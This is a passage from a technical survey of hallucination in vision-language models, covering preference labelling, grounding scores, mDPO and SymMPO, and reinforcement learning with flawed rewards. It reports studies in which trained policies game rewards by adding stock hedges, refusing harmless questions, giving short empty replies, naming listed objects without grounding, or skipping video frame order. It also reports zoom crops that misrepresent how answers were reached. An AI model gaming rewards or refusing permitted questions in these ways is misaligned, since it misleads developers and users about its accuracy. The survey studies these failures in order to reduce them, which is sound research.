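Silkie (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023) was the first model trained on these labels. It was made from Qwen-VL-Chat, using DPO and an earlier version of the dataset with 80,000 questions. Its score on MMHal-Bench, the benchmark built for LLaVA-RLHF, rose from 2.89 to 3.02, a record at the time. The share of answers with a hallucination fell only from 43% to 41%, or about two answers in 96, according to figures from other papers compiled in *mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024).

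Silkie improved more on Object HalBench, where the share of detailed photograph descriptions that mentioned at least one absent object fell from 36.0% to 25.3%. On AMBER, Cover, the share of an image's objects that a description mentions, rose from 53.2% to 55.8%, so Silkie did not simply name fewer objects. The labels also reflected more than answer length, since the MMHal-Bench score dropped to 2.59 when Li, Xie and colleagues always marked the longest answer as preferred. These results date from 2023 and the model is long out of date, but researchers still train on the dataset.

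### Adding hedges to 96 answers

Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether current judges reward style by itself. They took LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers to the 96 MMHal-Bench questions and edited them by fixed rules:

1. Turn plain statements into hedged ones, so that "there is" becomes "there appears to be."
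2. Open with "Based on the visual information in the image."
3. Close with one of five stock sentences that contain no checkable claim.

One original answer reads "No one is sitting on the bench. It is empty." The edited version says that no one "appears to be sitting" there and that the bench "appears to be empty," then ends with "The image captures this moment with clarity, allowing for a detailed observation."

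| Judge | Score before | Score after | Rise | Answers flagged as hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.38 | 2.58 | 0.20 | 54, then 51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.19 | 2.35 | 0.17 | 60, then 59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.13 | 2.29 | 0.17 | 61, then 58 |

All three score increases are statistically significant. The changes in flagged answers are too small to mean much by themselves, though they all go in the same direction.

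On a scale from 0 to 6, a rise of 0.2 is small. It could come from one answer in five gaining a single point, which would change a preference label only when two answers were already close. But it is larger than Silkie's total gain of 0.13 on the same benchmark, although the comparison is rough because the judges and models differ. A developer could not tell from the score whether a gain of that size after training came from better accuracy or a few stock phrases.

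Liang and colleagues made all three edits at once, so the hedges, the opening and the closing sentence could each be responsible for the result. They also used the benchmark's standard prompt, which leaves out the picture. A judge given the picture might be less affected by the edits.

### Whether a hedge deserves a better score

One objection is that a good judge should prefer "there appears to be a bench" to "there is a bench" when the picture is unclear, because the weaker claim is more honest. The judges flagged more than half of the original answers as hallucinated, so expressing doubt was appropriate more often than not.

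This could justify fewer hallucination flags, but the flags explain only part of the rise. On the MMHal-Bench scale, an answer gains at least three points if the judge stops counting it as hallucinated and its informativeness stays the same. Gemini's scores rose by about 19 points in total over the 96 answers. Three fewer flags account for about nine of those points, so the other ten or so must come from higher marks for informativeness. For Claude, about three points come from flags and 13 from informativeness, and for GPT-5.5, about nine and seven. Hedging a claim adds no information, and neither do the opening phrase and the closing sentence.

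The rules also added hedges wherever the wording allowed, whether or not the picture was unclear. Hedges are useful to a reader if they distinguish doubtful claims from the rest, which they can't do when every claim is hedged. Liang and colleagues do not break down the scores by whether the original answer was right. That breakdown would help show whether the judge rewards honest doubt, because if it does, adding hedges should raise the scores of wrong answers but not right ones.

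### From the labels to the policy

Liang and colleagues then looked for the same preference in VLFeedback. They compared answers whose lengths differed by no more than 15%, and counted 2,664 hedges in the preferred answers and 1,794 in the rejected ones, a ratio of 1.48. For "appears to be" and its variants the ratio was 1.85. The share of answers with at least one hedge differed much less (60.6% of preferred answers and 55.5% of rejected ones), so the gap comes mostly from answers that hedge repeatedly.

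The ratio does not prove that GPT-4V rated answers higher for hedging. The dataset mixes strong and weak models, and GPT-4V's own answers got by far the highest ratings. If GPT-4V also hedges more than the other 11 models, preferred answers would contain more hedges even if hedging had no effect on the ratings. Counting hedges separately within each model's answers would distinguish the two explanations.

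DPO raises the odds of any wording that is more common in preferred answers, regardless of why it is more common, and the loss doesn't limit the increase to the ratio in the data. After training on pairs labelled by GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5-7B produced 2.3 times as many hedges on three benchmarks (4,263, up from 1,874). On MMHal-Bench, the share of its answers with at least one hedge rose from 11% to 55%.

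Some of that increase may be due to longer answers, because the counts are totals and the paper does not give the lengths. Liang and colleagues also did not count hedges in the output of a policy trained on the same answers with different labels, so they cannot say how much of the hedging came from the labels and how much from training on other models' writing.

They conclude that the policy learned the judge's favourite phrases "rather than visual grounding," but their results suggest it learned some of both. AMBER's Hal fell from 35.6% to 32.7% after training, while Cover rose from 51.8% to 54.3%. Hedging alone would not produce these changes, because both measures treat "there may be a bench" the same as "there is a bench."

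### A grounding score built from shared features

Liang and colleagues instead take the label from a VLM's internal state, not from a judge's verdict. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites this state as a list of features. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the state at each token is 4,096 numbers. The autoencoder converts them into 20,480 features, of which at most 64 can be active at once, and learns to rebuild the original numbers from the active ones. Because so few are active, a single feature often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as zebras.

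The modality-aware version, MA-SAE, divides the features into three banks:

- **Visual:** only image tokens can activate these features. They tend to respond to backgrounds and general scenery.
- **Textual:** only text tokens can activate these. Several respond to hedges such as "seems to" and "might be."
- **Shared:** both kinds of token can activate these. One responds to pictures of zebras and to the word "zebra."

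An extra training term makes each shared feature rise and fall together in images and the text that goes with them. The grounding score then uses the shared bank alone:

grounding score = shared features active in both answer and image / shared features active in the answer

In a simplified version of the example with the woman on the phone, each concept has one feature. The true caption activates "woman", "talking" and "phone". The image activates all three, so the caption scores 3/3, or 1. The false caption also activates "sitting" and "bench", which the image does not, so that caption scores 3/5, or 0.6. If the true caption begins with "There appears to be", the hedge activates only textual features and the score stays at 1. The higher-scoring answer in each preference pair becomes the preferred one.

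The formula can favour short answers, much as a judge favours detail, because it does not reward covering more of the picture. A detailed caption with nine supported features and one unsupported feature gets 0.9, which is lower than the three-feature caption's score. In the VLFeedback pairs labelled using LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores, the shorter answer was preferred 76% of the time.

The score also depends on how the VLM represents the image. In the experiment, each policy's labels came from an autoencoder trained on that policy's internal states. If the encoder gives a shadow the features of a bench, a caption that wrongly mentions a bench will look grounded. LLaVA-RLHF's reward model shared its policy's blind spots for a similar reason.

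### Grounding labels against GPT-4V's labels

Liang and colleagues trained three VLMs with DPO on the same pairs of VLFeedback answers and changed only the rule for choosing the preferred answer.

| Policy | Labels | AMBER Hal (%) | AMBER Cover (%) | Object HalBench, descriptions with an absent object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | No training | 35.6 | 51.8 | 52.7 |
| | GPT-4V | 32.7 | 54.3 | 43.7 |
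| | Grounding score | 17.2 | 48.0 | 18.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | No training | 30.8 | 51.8 | 50.7 |
| | GPT-4V | 33.6 | 54.8 | 41.3 |
| | Grounding score | 17.9 | 49.6 | 26.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | No training | 62.4 | 71.2 | 27.0 |
| | GPT-4V | 63.2 | 71.2 | 30.3 |
| | Grounding score | 57.4 | 72.5 | 21.0 |

All three models hallucinated less after training on the grounding labels. The two LLaVA models did so partly by saying less, as their lower Cover scores show. InternVL3-8B, the newest of the three, hallucinated slightly more after training on GPT-4V's labels than before, so the labels that had helped Silkie did not help this better model.

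Three further checks suggest that brevity is not the whole explanation. In the first, Liang and colleagues took more than 2,000 true captions and changed one object in each to a plausible one that was not in the image, such as a fork to a knife. The two captions in each pair barely differ in length or style. The grounding score was higher for the true caption 88% to 91% of the time, depending on the VLM, while an AI judge picked the true caption 79% of the time.

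They also compared the two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 442 AMBER images where both named exactly the same true objects. Hal was 15.8% with grounding labels and 31.7% with GPT-4V's labels, about the same gap as on the whole benchmark.

Finally, they had each policy write its own candidate answers, which made the two answers in a pair more similar in length. Grounding labels now gave slightly higher Cover than the judge's labels for all three models, and still gave less hallucination. Their lead in AMBER Hal shrank from 15.5 points to 4.9 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which suggests that length differences had exaggerated it. But for InternVL3-8B, the lead grew from 5.8 points to 15.2.

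The main comparison is with GPT-4V's ratings from 2023, so it does not show that the grounding score would beat labels from a current judge. The tests also count only objects, and "a man feeding a horse" mentions the same objects as "a horse feeding a man". Liang and colleagues expect the internal states to differ between such captions, but they have not tested whether the score can tell them apart.

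### How DPO can ignore the image

Better labels may not be enough, because a model trained with DPO can learn from a correct label without using the image. Wang, Zhou and colleagues showed this by training Bunny, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 pairs from the Silkie data, once with the images and once without. The version trained without images scored about the same on MMHal-Bench, or slightly better. Text-only reward models had also performed almost as well as those trained with images.

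Ordinary DPO had raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so there was little improvement to lose without the images. Still, the result shows that the images contributed almost nothing to that small gain.

The loss allows this because it depends only on how much training has changed the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. Suppose the policy learns to raise the log-probability of any answer with a hedge by 2, whatever the picture shows. If only the preferred answer contains a hedge and β is 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to −log σ(0.2), or 0.60. A policy that used the picture to produce the same change in the gap would have the same loss.

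### A term that compares images

Wang, Zhou and colleagues' method, mDPO, adds a second comparison in which the answer stays the same and the image changes:

−log σ( β · log(π(A | image) / π_ref(A | image)) − β · log(π(A | crop) / π_ref(A | crop)) )

A is the preferred answer, and the crop is a small random piece of the original picture. The hedging habit adds 2 to the answer's log-probability with either image, so the two parts cancel and the loss stays at 0.69. To lower the loss, the policy has to raise the answer's log-probability more with the full picture than with the crop.

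A third term, called an anchor, penalises the policy if the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was before training. Ordinary DPO allows this drop as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further.

| Policy | Training | MMHal-Bench score | Object HalBench, descriptions with an absent object (%) | AMBER Cover (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B | None | 2.11 | 43.0 | 75.6 |
| | DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 | 74.1 |
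| | mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 2.19 | 54.7 | 51.8 |
| | DPO | 2.14 | 49.0 | 55.1 |
| | mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7 | 52.4 |

Removing the image term from mDPO lowered Bunny's MMHal-Bench score from 2.96 to 2.36, and removing the anchor lowered it to 2.50, so the image term matters more. About half of mDPO's lead over DPO for Bunny came from one of the benchmark's eight categories, questions with a false premise about the picture. Bunny averaged 4.17 on these questions after mDPO and 1.50 after DPO. A model that ignores the image should do worst on this kind of question. As with the grounding labels, some of the reduction in hallucination came with lower Cover.

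The image term does not remove the incentive to hedge, because the ordinary DPO term is still part of the total loss. A policy can also reduce the image term without checking any claim, by recognising crops and lowering the probability of every detailed answer about them. The choice of rejected image therefore matters. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues used random photographs instead of crops, 40.7% of Bunny's descriptions mentioned an absent object, not much better than the 44.3% after ordinary DPO. They think random images are too easy to recognise as wrong.

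### What later work found

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, found a gap in the mathematics. DPO rests on writing an answer's reward as

r = β · log(π / π_ref) + β · log Z

where Z depends on the image and the question but not on the answer. When two answers share an image, Z is the same for both and cancels. In mDPO's image term the images differ, so a remainder is left over, and mDPO drops it. The term may still be useful, but it no longer follows from the theory behind DPO.

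Their alternative, SymMPO, takes two similar photographs and a suitable answer to each, A and B. It trains the policy to prefer A to B for the first photograph and B to A for the second. Each comparison uses a single image, so Z cancels. A policy that ignores the images cannot do well on both comparisons, because any general preference for A that helps with the first hurts at least as much with the second.

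They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with all three methods on the same 21,400 images and prompts:

| Training | Object HalBench, descriptions with an absent object (%) | AMBER yes/no accuracy (%) | MMHal-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 71.8 | 2.26 |
| DPO | 12.9 | 71.3 | 2.44 |
| mDPO | 19.9 | 80.6 | 2.71 |
| SymMPO | 19.5 | 82.6 | 2.89 |

Comparing images clearly helped with direct questions about the picture, but ordinary DPO did best on detailed descriptions, the opposite of what Wang, Zhou and colleagues had found. Liu and colleagues suspect errors of fine detail in the captions behind their preference pairs, but this does not explain why DPO did better with the same captions. The quality of the pairs evidently matters a lot, since training with DPO on the Silkie data had barely helped LLaVA on this test.

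To make rejected images harder to spot, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, edited one detail of each photograph and left the rest almost unchanged. They retested the older methods on two newer VLMs and averaged the scores over five benchmarks. With synthetic images, mDPO led DPO by 1.3 points on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave and 0.7 on LLaVA-OneVision. With the edited images, those leads were 1.6 and 0.2 points. Their own method, which puts both images in one prompt and specifies which one the model should use, beat the best alternative by 0.3 to 1.2 points.

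*Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, a September 2026 paper on VLMs that read scans of tissue slides, notes that these images are too large to edit faithfully. It instead pairs each slide with a second real slide that has the opposite verified finding.

Liang and colleagues also found that mDPO's image term partly made up for the weaknesses of GPT-4V's labels in one model but not in another. With those labels, switching from DPO to mDPO cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's Hal score on AMBER from 32.7% to 23.7%, and grounding labels lowered it further, to 19.4%. For InternVL3-8B, the switch made almost no difference with GPT-4V's labels (63.2% and 63.4%), while grounding labels lowered the score to 57.1%.

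## Reinforcement learning against flawed visual rewards

DPO trains a policy on existing answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy generates new answers throughout training, so it can discover high-scoring habits absent from the original data. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained policies on several flawed rewards and measured what the policies learned.

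The policies were Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Their main task was to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Yao and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on 2,439 example responses and then trained it with GRPO on 649 questions. They compared each model's responses before and after GRPO on 320 test questions, 239 of them harmless.

### A reward that checks only the form

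The simplest reward checks whether a response contains a refusal phrase, such as "I cannot", and whether the question's risk label calls for one. It uses neither the image nor a reference answer. (The paper calls this reward "outcome-only".)

| Question | Refusal | Any other response |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

The policy doesn't receive the label, so it has to predict it. If a question is either risky, with probability p, or harmless, a refusal earns an average reward of 3p − 1.5(1 − p), and any other response earns the negative of that. Refusing therefore earns the higher reward whenever p is above one third, and it always does on ambiguous questions.

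The reward also subtracts 0.01 points per word and adds 0.1 if the response has more than five words. A useful 100-word answer to a harmless question earns 0.60, while any six-word reply that isn't a refusal earns 1.54, even if it has nothing to do with the picture.

A second reward, called answer-aware, gives the refusal rule less weight and adds up to 3 points for using the same words as a reference answer. Like CIDEr, it compares wording without using the image.

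### Counting newly rewarded failures

The final arbiter is Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger VLM. It reads the image, the question, the risk label and the reference answer, and decides whether a response is hacking. Its instructions list unnecessary refusals, generic replies that ignore the question, and similar faults. The reward hacking rate is

RHR = share of all the trained policy's responses that the arbiter labels as hacking

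The policy could have inherited these faults from the model it started as. Yao and colleagues therefore also calculate a newly rewarded failure rate:

NRFR = the same share, counting only responses that earn more reward than the earlier model's response to the same question

Suppose the arbiter labels 40 of 100 responses as hacking, so the RHR is 40%. The reward rose on 60 of the questions, and 30 of those responses are hacking, so the NRFR is 50%. On the other 40 questions, the rate is 25%. This difference suggests that GRPO is reinforcing the faults, because there would be no obvious reason for faults left over from before training to cluster where the reward rose.

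NRFR exceeded RHR for the 2B and 32B models under both rewards, although the paper gives the values only in a chart. NRFR doesn't quite prove that training created the failures, because it doesn't account for the arbiter's verdict on the earlier response. For instance, a long, unnecessary refusal that became a shorter one would count as newly rewarded.

The arbiter also scored the old and new responses from 0 to 10, and this direct comparison closes most of this gap. Under the form-only reward, the 2B model's average score fell by 0.98 points, so its responses got worse by the arbiter's standard while their reward rose.

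Under the reward formula, switching from an answer to a refusal on a harmless question lowers the reward by 3 points, more than the length rule could add back at the response lengths used in training. The newly rewarded failures on harmless questions are therefore more likely to be answers that became short and empty, or refusals that became shorter, than new refusals.

### Larger models and better rewards

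The table gives the reward hacking rate on clearly risky or harmless questions. The last column is for a reward that adds a keyword check for visual evidence.

| Policy | Form-only (%) | Answer-aware (%) | With keyword evidence check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4B | 33.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8B | 19.1 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32B | 18.3 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

Larger models did better, but under the form-only reward almost all of the improvement was reached by 8B parameters. At 32B, 54.9% of responses still scored lower than the earlier model's. Only 18.3% of responses counted as hacking, so at least two thirds of the responses that got worse had some milder fault. With the answer-aware reward, 26.4% of responses got worse, and the average score rose slightly.

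When both training and testing included ambiguous questions, the 2B model's hacking rate rose to 48.1% under the form-only reward and 30.6% under the answer-aware one. The first increase is unsurprising, since the form-only reward gives credit for refusing questions that the reference responses answer with a brief safety note.

The hacking rate also depended on the algorithm. In a stress test where one exact refusal phrase scored 5 points and most other responses scored −1, the rate was 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO. RLOO compares each response's score with the average of the others but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the spread of the scores. If one response in eight uses the phrase and the rest score −1, that response's advantage is 6 with RLOO and 2.65 with GRPO. Dividing by the spread dampens an extreme reward like this one, but it also magnifies tiny differences, as with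 the two captions of the woman on the phone.

Yao and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem. When they trained the 2B model on chart questions and rewarded only format, the reward rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose 1.1-fold. Such ratios depend heavily on the starting values, and a format score can start close to zero. But the arbiter's scores also fell during this training, so slow progress alone doesn't explain the gap between reward and accuracy.

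### Right answers with invented evidence

A policy can still receive full reward for an answer with made-up reasons if only the final answer is checked. Suppose a chart shows that sales peaked in 2019 at 42 units. The responses "2019, because its bar reaches 42" and "2019, because its bar reaches 58" both receive full reward because the year is right. When GRPO compares them with wrong answers, it makes both more likely, including the one with the false number. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe this as a general limit of outcome-only rewards, which can't distinguish an answer based on the image from a lucky guess.

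Yao and colleagues call the problem evidence hacking. Their first remedy was to reward visual evidence with a keyword check. Before training, a VLM listed the objects, people, attributes and actions in each picture, with an average of 19 entries. The check then added two terms to the answer-aware reward:

- **Evidence bonus:** 0.75 × √(share of the list that the response mentions)
- **Hallucination penalty:** 1.6 × (share of the response's content words found in neither the list nor the reference answer)

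With 19 entries, mentioning one earns 0.17 points and mentioning four earns 0.34. The formula doesn't depend on what the response claims about them. If the list for the woman on the phone includes "phone" and "sign", the false statement "The phone is on the sign" earns the bonus and incurs no penalty. If she is wearing a scarf that the list omits, correctly mentioning the scarf counts as a hallucination. The captions in LLaVA-RLHF had the same weakness when they omitted details.

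The hacking rate was higher with the keyword check than without it at every size. Yao and colleagues conclude that unreliable visual checks are "actively harmful", because the policy learns to mention listed objects without using the picture. But the differences of 2.2 to 3.4 points amount to only seven to eleven responses out of 320. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the 2B model on the set with ambiguous questions, where the rate rose from 30.6% to 36.7%. The bonus and the penalty were also tested only together, so the experiment can't show which one raised the rate.

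A more basic problem is that the hacking rate barely measures invented evidence. The arbiter's list of faults covers refusals and generic replies in detail but omits specific, relevant answers that cite something absent from the image. The arbiter might still penalise such answers, but its instructions don't require it to.

Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, measure this more directly. They split a model's written reasoning into steps that describe the image and steps that draw conclusions, then have a VLM judge check whether each description is true, so they can detect false descriptions even when the final answer is right. They compare the judge's verdicts with people's. They also use the judge to find false descriptions and have the model rewrite them, which makes false descriptions less common without reducing accuracy.

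### A VLM as checker and final arbiter

Yao and colleagues' second remedy replaced the keyword terms with a VLM's verdict on the image, question and response. After weighting by one half, a grounded response earns 1 point, a partly grounded one 0.25 and an ungrounded one −1. They guarded against the keyword trick by instructing the VLM to class "I cannot assist. The image contains knives." as ungrounded, because it lists objects without reasoning about them.

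With this check, the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Both the checker and the task changed, since the keyword check ran on the safety questions and the VLM check on charts. The paper nevertheless presents this as a controlled comparison in which only the checker's reliability changed. Charts may be easier to verify, or leave less room for vague answers. Running both checkers on both tasks would have shown whether the task affected the result.

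Another weakness of the chart result is that Qwen3-VL-235B was both the checker during training and the final arbiter. If it misreads a small label, the policy can earn points for repeating the misreading, and the arbiter will probably accept it again. So the lower rate could partly reflect a policy that has learned what this VLM accepts.

The arbiter for the safety questions played no part in training, but it could still be biased. VLM judges tend to prefer detailed replies. The form-only reward encourages short replies, while the answer-aware reward encourages replies that match a reference, so an arbiter with that preference would exaggerate the difference between the two rewards. The comparison prompt also identifies which response came from the trained model and always lists the earlier model's response first.

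Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their rates may reflect the arbiter's biases, and they did not have people check a sample. The fall from 42.6% to 25.5% at 2B is probably too large for bias alone to explain, especially as unnecessary refusals are easy to recognise, but bias could explain differences of two or three points.

Nor did any of these rewards come from human preferences. They are rules written by the researchers, plus one prompted VLM. The experiment shows what reinforcement learning does with a known flaw, and the known formula makes the cause easier to trace. It can't show how often a reward model trained on people's comparisons has such a flaw. (LLaVA-RLHF's reward model was of that kind, and its policy apparently learned to write longer answers instead of more accurate ones.)

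### Zooming in on the wrong place

Some VLMs can zoom in on part of an image while they reason, which should make their evidence easier to check. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. Training had rewarded them for zooming in, whether or not they chose the right place.

Liu, Pan and colleagues replaced the enlarged crops with crops from elsewhere in the same image and measured the change in accuracy on V*, a visual search test. In a separate run, they put mistakes into the written reasoning instead. They also had GPT-4o try to answer each question from the original crops alone.

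| Model | Accuracy change with wrong crops | Accuracy change with mistakes in the text | Crops sufficient to answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −1.1 | −13.1 | 59.4 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −1.6 | −8.2 | 41.0 |
| Liu, Pan and colleagues' model | −3.7 | −17.8 | 75.9 |

The first two models hardly depended on the image regions they had zoomed in on, so these crops were poor evidence of how the models reached their answers and could easily mislead a user who inspected them. The full image was still available and may have been enough, so the models did not necessarily ignore the picture.

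The third model earned a reward only if another VLM could answer the question from its crops alone. A crop of the whole image contains everything, so without a further term that favoured small crops, the policy learned to select very large areas, sometimes all of it. With both terms, the crops became more useful and had more influence on the answers. But better evidence didn't consistently bring higher accuracy, so a developer who tracks only accuracy has little reason to ask for it.

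Another option is to make the visual check a condition instead of a bonus. In *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) test whether the policy has perceived the relevant details and stop the update on that example if it hasn't, so the policy can't make up for false evidence with reward earned elsewhere. Their method scored 6.6% higher than ordinary GRPO on MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams, but it still needs a reliable check of perception.

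A model that perceives an image correctly may still answer wrongly. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) found that accuracy depended more on whether the model used the visual evidence in its reasoning than on whether it had perceived that evidence. Anchoring errors in judges are a similar problem.

### Models trained to reason

Earlier work had suggested that reinforcement learning could weaken grounding. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight VLMs trained to reason step by step with the Qwen2.5-VL models they had started from. All eight hallucinated more than the original models on five tests of perception, and those that had first imitated written reasoning did worse than those trained only with reinforcement learning.

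Liu, Xu and colleagues attribute this to attention, which moved away from the image as the reasoning grew longer. But when they varied the length of the reasoning, performance first rose and then fell, so some reasoning was better than almost none. They did not train the eight models themselves, and the models differed in data and method as well as in whether they had been trained to imitate written reasoning, so the ranking of training methods is only suggestive.

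*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) later found a correlation above 0.96 between hallucination rates in a model's reasoning and in its final answer. Hallucinations were about five times as common in steps where the reasoning wandered by association. The model seems to carry false details from its reasoning into its answer, although a hard picture could also cause errors in both.

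In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (April 2026), Zhang, Peng and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL on about 2,100 geometry problems whose diagrams had been replaced with blank images or with diagrams from other problems. The table gives average accuracy on four visual mathematics tests, with the correct images restored.

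| Images during training | 3B model (%) | 7B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.72 | 50.89 |
| Correct | 44.74 | 53.52 |
| Blank | 42.25 | 53.15 |
| From other problems | 42.45 | 54.23 |

The correct diagrams contributed nothing measurable to the 7B model's gain but accounted for about half of the 3B model's. Without a diagram, the 7B model initially solved 9.7% of the geometry test problems by guessing or from the text, and GRPO can reinforce whatever sound reasoning led to those answers. A reward for the final answer can therefore raise a score meant to measure visual ability by improving reasoning alone.

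The normally trained 7B model still used images, since its score fell from 53.52% to 30.68% when Zhang, Peng and colleagues blanked them in the tests. A model can reason better and still ground its answers poorly, which may be why gains on mathematics are such a poor guide to hallucination.

Results from newer models complicate the 2025 finding. *HalluWorld* (2026) compared Anthropic's models with and without extended thinking. Thinking reduced Claude Opus 4.6's errors on perception questions from 3.7% to 1.7%, but raised its errors on questions about cause and effect from 20.1% to 25.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. The answers to the perception questions were in the supplied context, which was not necessarily an image, and the comparison tested the effect of thinking during use, not training. Still, the results suggest that longer reasoning can reduce errors about facts in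 the context and increase errors when a model must predict what happens next.

### When a video model stops using the order of events

These studies compare models before and after training. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, June 2026) followed one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, through GRPO on questions about videos. It tested whether shuffling a video's frames changed the model's answer. The 640 test questions concerned the order or progress of events, so shuffling should usually affect the answer.

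Even early in training, 75% to 78% of answers stayed the same. Between about steps 16 and 24 the share jumped to 91%, and a second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve. Xu then added a penalty of strength λ for right answers that survived the shuffle:

reward = 0.9 × correct + 0.1 × right format − λ × (correct and unchanged by shuffling)

| λ | Unchanged answers (%) | Accuracy (%) | Right and unchanged (%) | Right and changed (%) |
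|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 82 | 78 | 4 |
| 1 | 67 | 61 | 47 | 14 |
| 2 | 48 | 55 | 38 | 17 |

The last column is accuracy minus the share of answers that were right and unchanged. With λ = 1, the model learned the shortcut almost fully, peaking at about 89% unchanged answers, then partly unlearned it. With λ = 2, the penalty suppressed the shortcut earlier.

Between λ = 0 and λ = 2, the share of answers that were right and unchanged fell by 40 points. The share that were right and depended on the order rose by only 13 points, so accuracy fell by 27 points overall. Xu argues that the penalty removes accuracy that the shortcut had inflated and leaves a core of answers based on the video, but these results support a less favourable reading.

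The formula may explain why. At λ = 1, a correct answer in the right format that stays the same after the frames are shuffled earns 0.9 + 0.1 − 1 = 0, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. If a single frame is enough to answer the question, a model that uses the video properly will give the same correct answer in either order and earn less than it would for a wrong one. A smaller λ would avoid this reversal. Shuffling also leaves every frame intact, so a model whose answer doesn't change didn't need the order but may still have used the video.

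The penalty also appeared to work better when added early. Xu added it with λ = 1 to the unpenalised model at three points and trained for 50 more steps each time. Unchanged answers fell to 60% when the penalty was added before the jump, but stayed between 78% and 88% when it was added after the shortcut was established. A developer would do better to start early, but the late run doesn't show that the shortcut is permanent. The model trained with λ = 1 from the start also formed the shortcut, then lost much of it within its 150 steps of training.

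### Rewarding the certainty that an image brings

Xu's penalty requires an altered video that ought to change the answer. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VES-RFT*, instead compare the policy's certainty with and without the image. Their signal, visual evidence sensitivity (VES), is based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for an even choice between yes and no and 0 for complete certainty:

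VES = entropy without the image − entropy with the image

Suppose the question is whether there is a bench beside the woman on the phone. The policy gives "yes" a probability of 60% from the question alone, for an entropy of 0.97 bits. The picture lowers the probability to 5% and the entropy to 0.29 bits, so VES is 0.68. VES is zero for a policy that gives the same answer with the same confidence whether or not it has the picture.

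VES alone doesn't distinguish a correct reading from a confident mistake. If the picture had instead raised the probability of "yes" to 95%, VES would also be 0.68. Hou and colleagues therefore add a correctness reward to a shaped version of VES and train on the sum with GRPO. The correctness reward depends on whether the answer matches the label for yes/no questions, and on the hallucination score from CHAIR or AMBER for captions.

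On a yes/no question, both entropies depend on the policy's probabilities, not on which answer it sampled. Every answer in a GRPO group would therefore get the same VES bonus, and subtracting the group's mean would cancel it. The bonus can affect training on these questions only if the shaping ties it to the sampled answer. Captions don't have this problem because the method estimates object probabilities from each caption separately.

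The method lowered the share of captions that mentioned an absent object by 12.8 points on a 7B version of LLaVA, and the share of mentioned objects that were absent by 1.8 points. According to the supplement to *VES-RFT*, accuracy on POPE rose from 82.0% to 87.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 84.8% to 88.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Both models still outperformed their untrained versions when the researchers blurred the pictures and covered parts of them, though Qwen2.5-VL's lead shrank from 4.1 points to 3.1.

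Using the same correctness check in training and evaluation is more likely to hide reward hacking than to reduce it, contrary to the supplement's claim. Any trick that exploits CHAIR's list of objects during training, such as naming fewer objects, will also improve the final CHAIR score. A different test, or people checking the captions, would provide better evidence.

The correctness reward also relies on labelled objects, mostly the 80 kinds in MSCOCO, although the abstract describes the objective as free of human annotation. The VES signal needs no labels, but it can't replace them because a policy trained on VES alone could raise its reward by becoming more certain of a wrong answer.

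## RLHF-V and RLAIF-V, feedback given claim by claim

A preference between two whole answers records which one the labeller chose but not why. Yu and colleagues, who developed RLHF-V, break down the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer into three parts:

difference = desired behaviour + shallow bias + noise

A label on a whole answer mixes three things. The first is the desired behaviour, which includes telling the truth about the picture. The second is shallow bias, meaning habits, such as a favourite word, that happen to be more common in preferred answers. The third is noise, meaning different ways of saying the same thing. A single claim, such as "a woman is sitting on a bench", leaves little room for differences in style, and a person or a model can check it against the picture.

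### Marking the false parts

Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, collected such labels from people. They had InstructBLIP, a VLM from 2023, write four descriptions of each of 4,000 MSCOCO photographs. Ten annotators then marked the segments of all 16,000 descriptions as accurate, inaccurate or analysis, with "unsure" as a last resort. The "analysis" label covers subjective remarks, such as a comment on the vibrancy of urban life. The resulting dataset is M-HalDetect.

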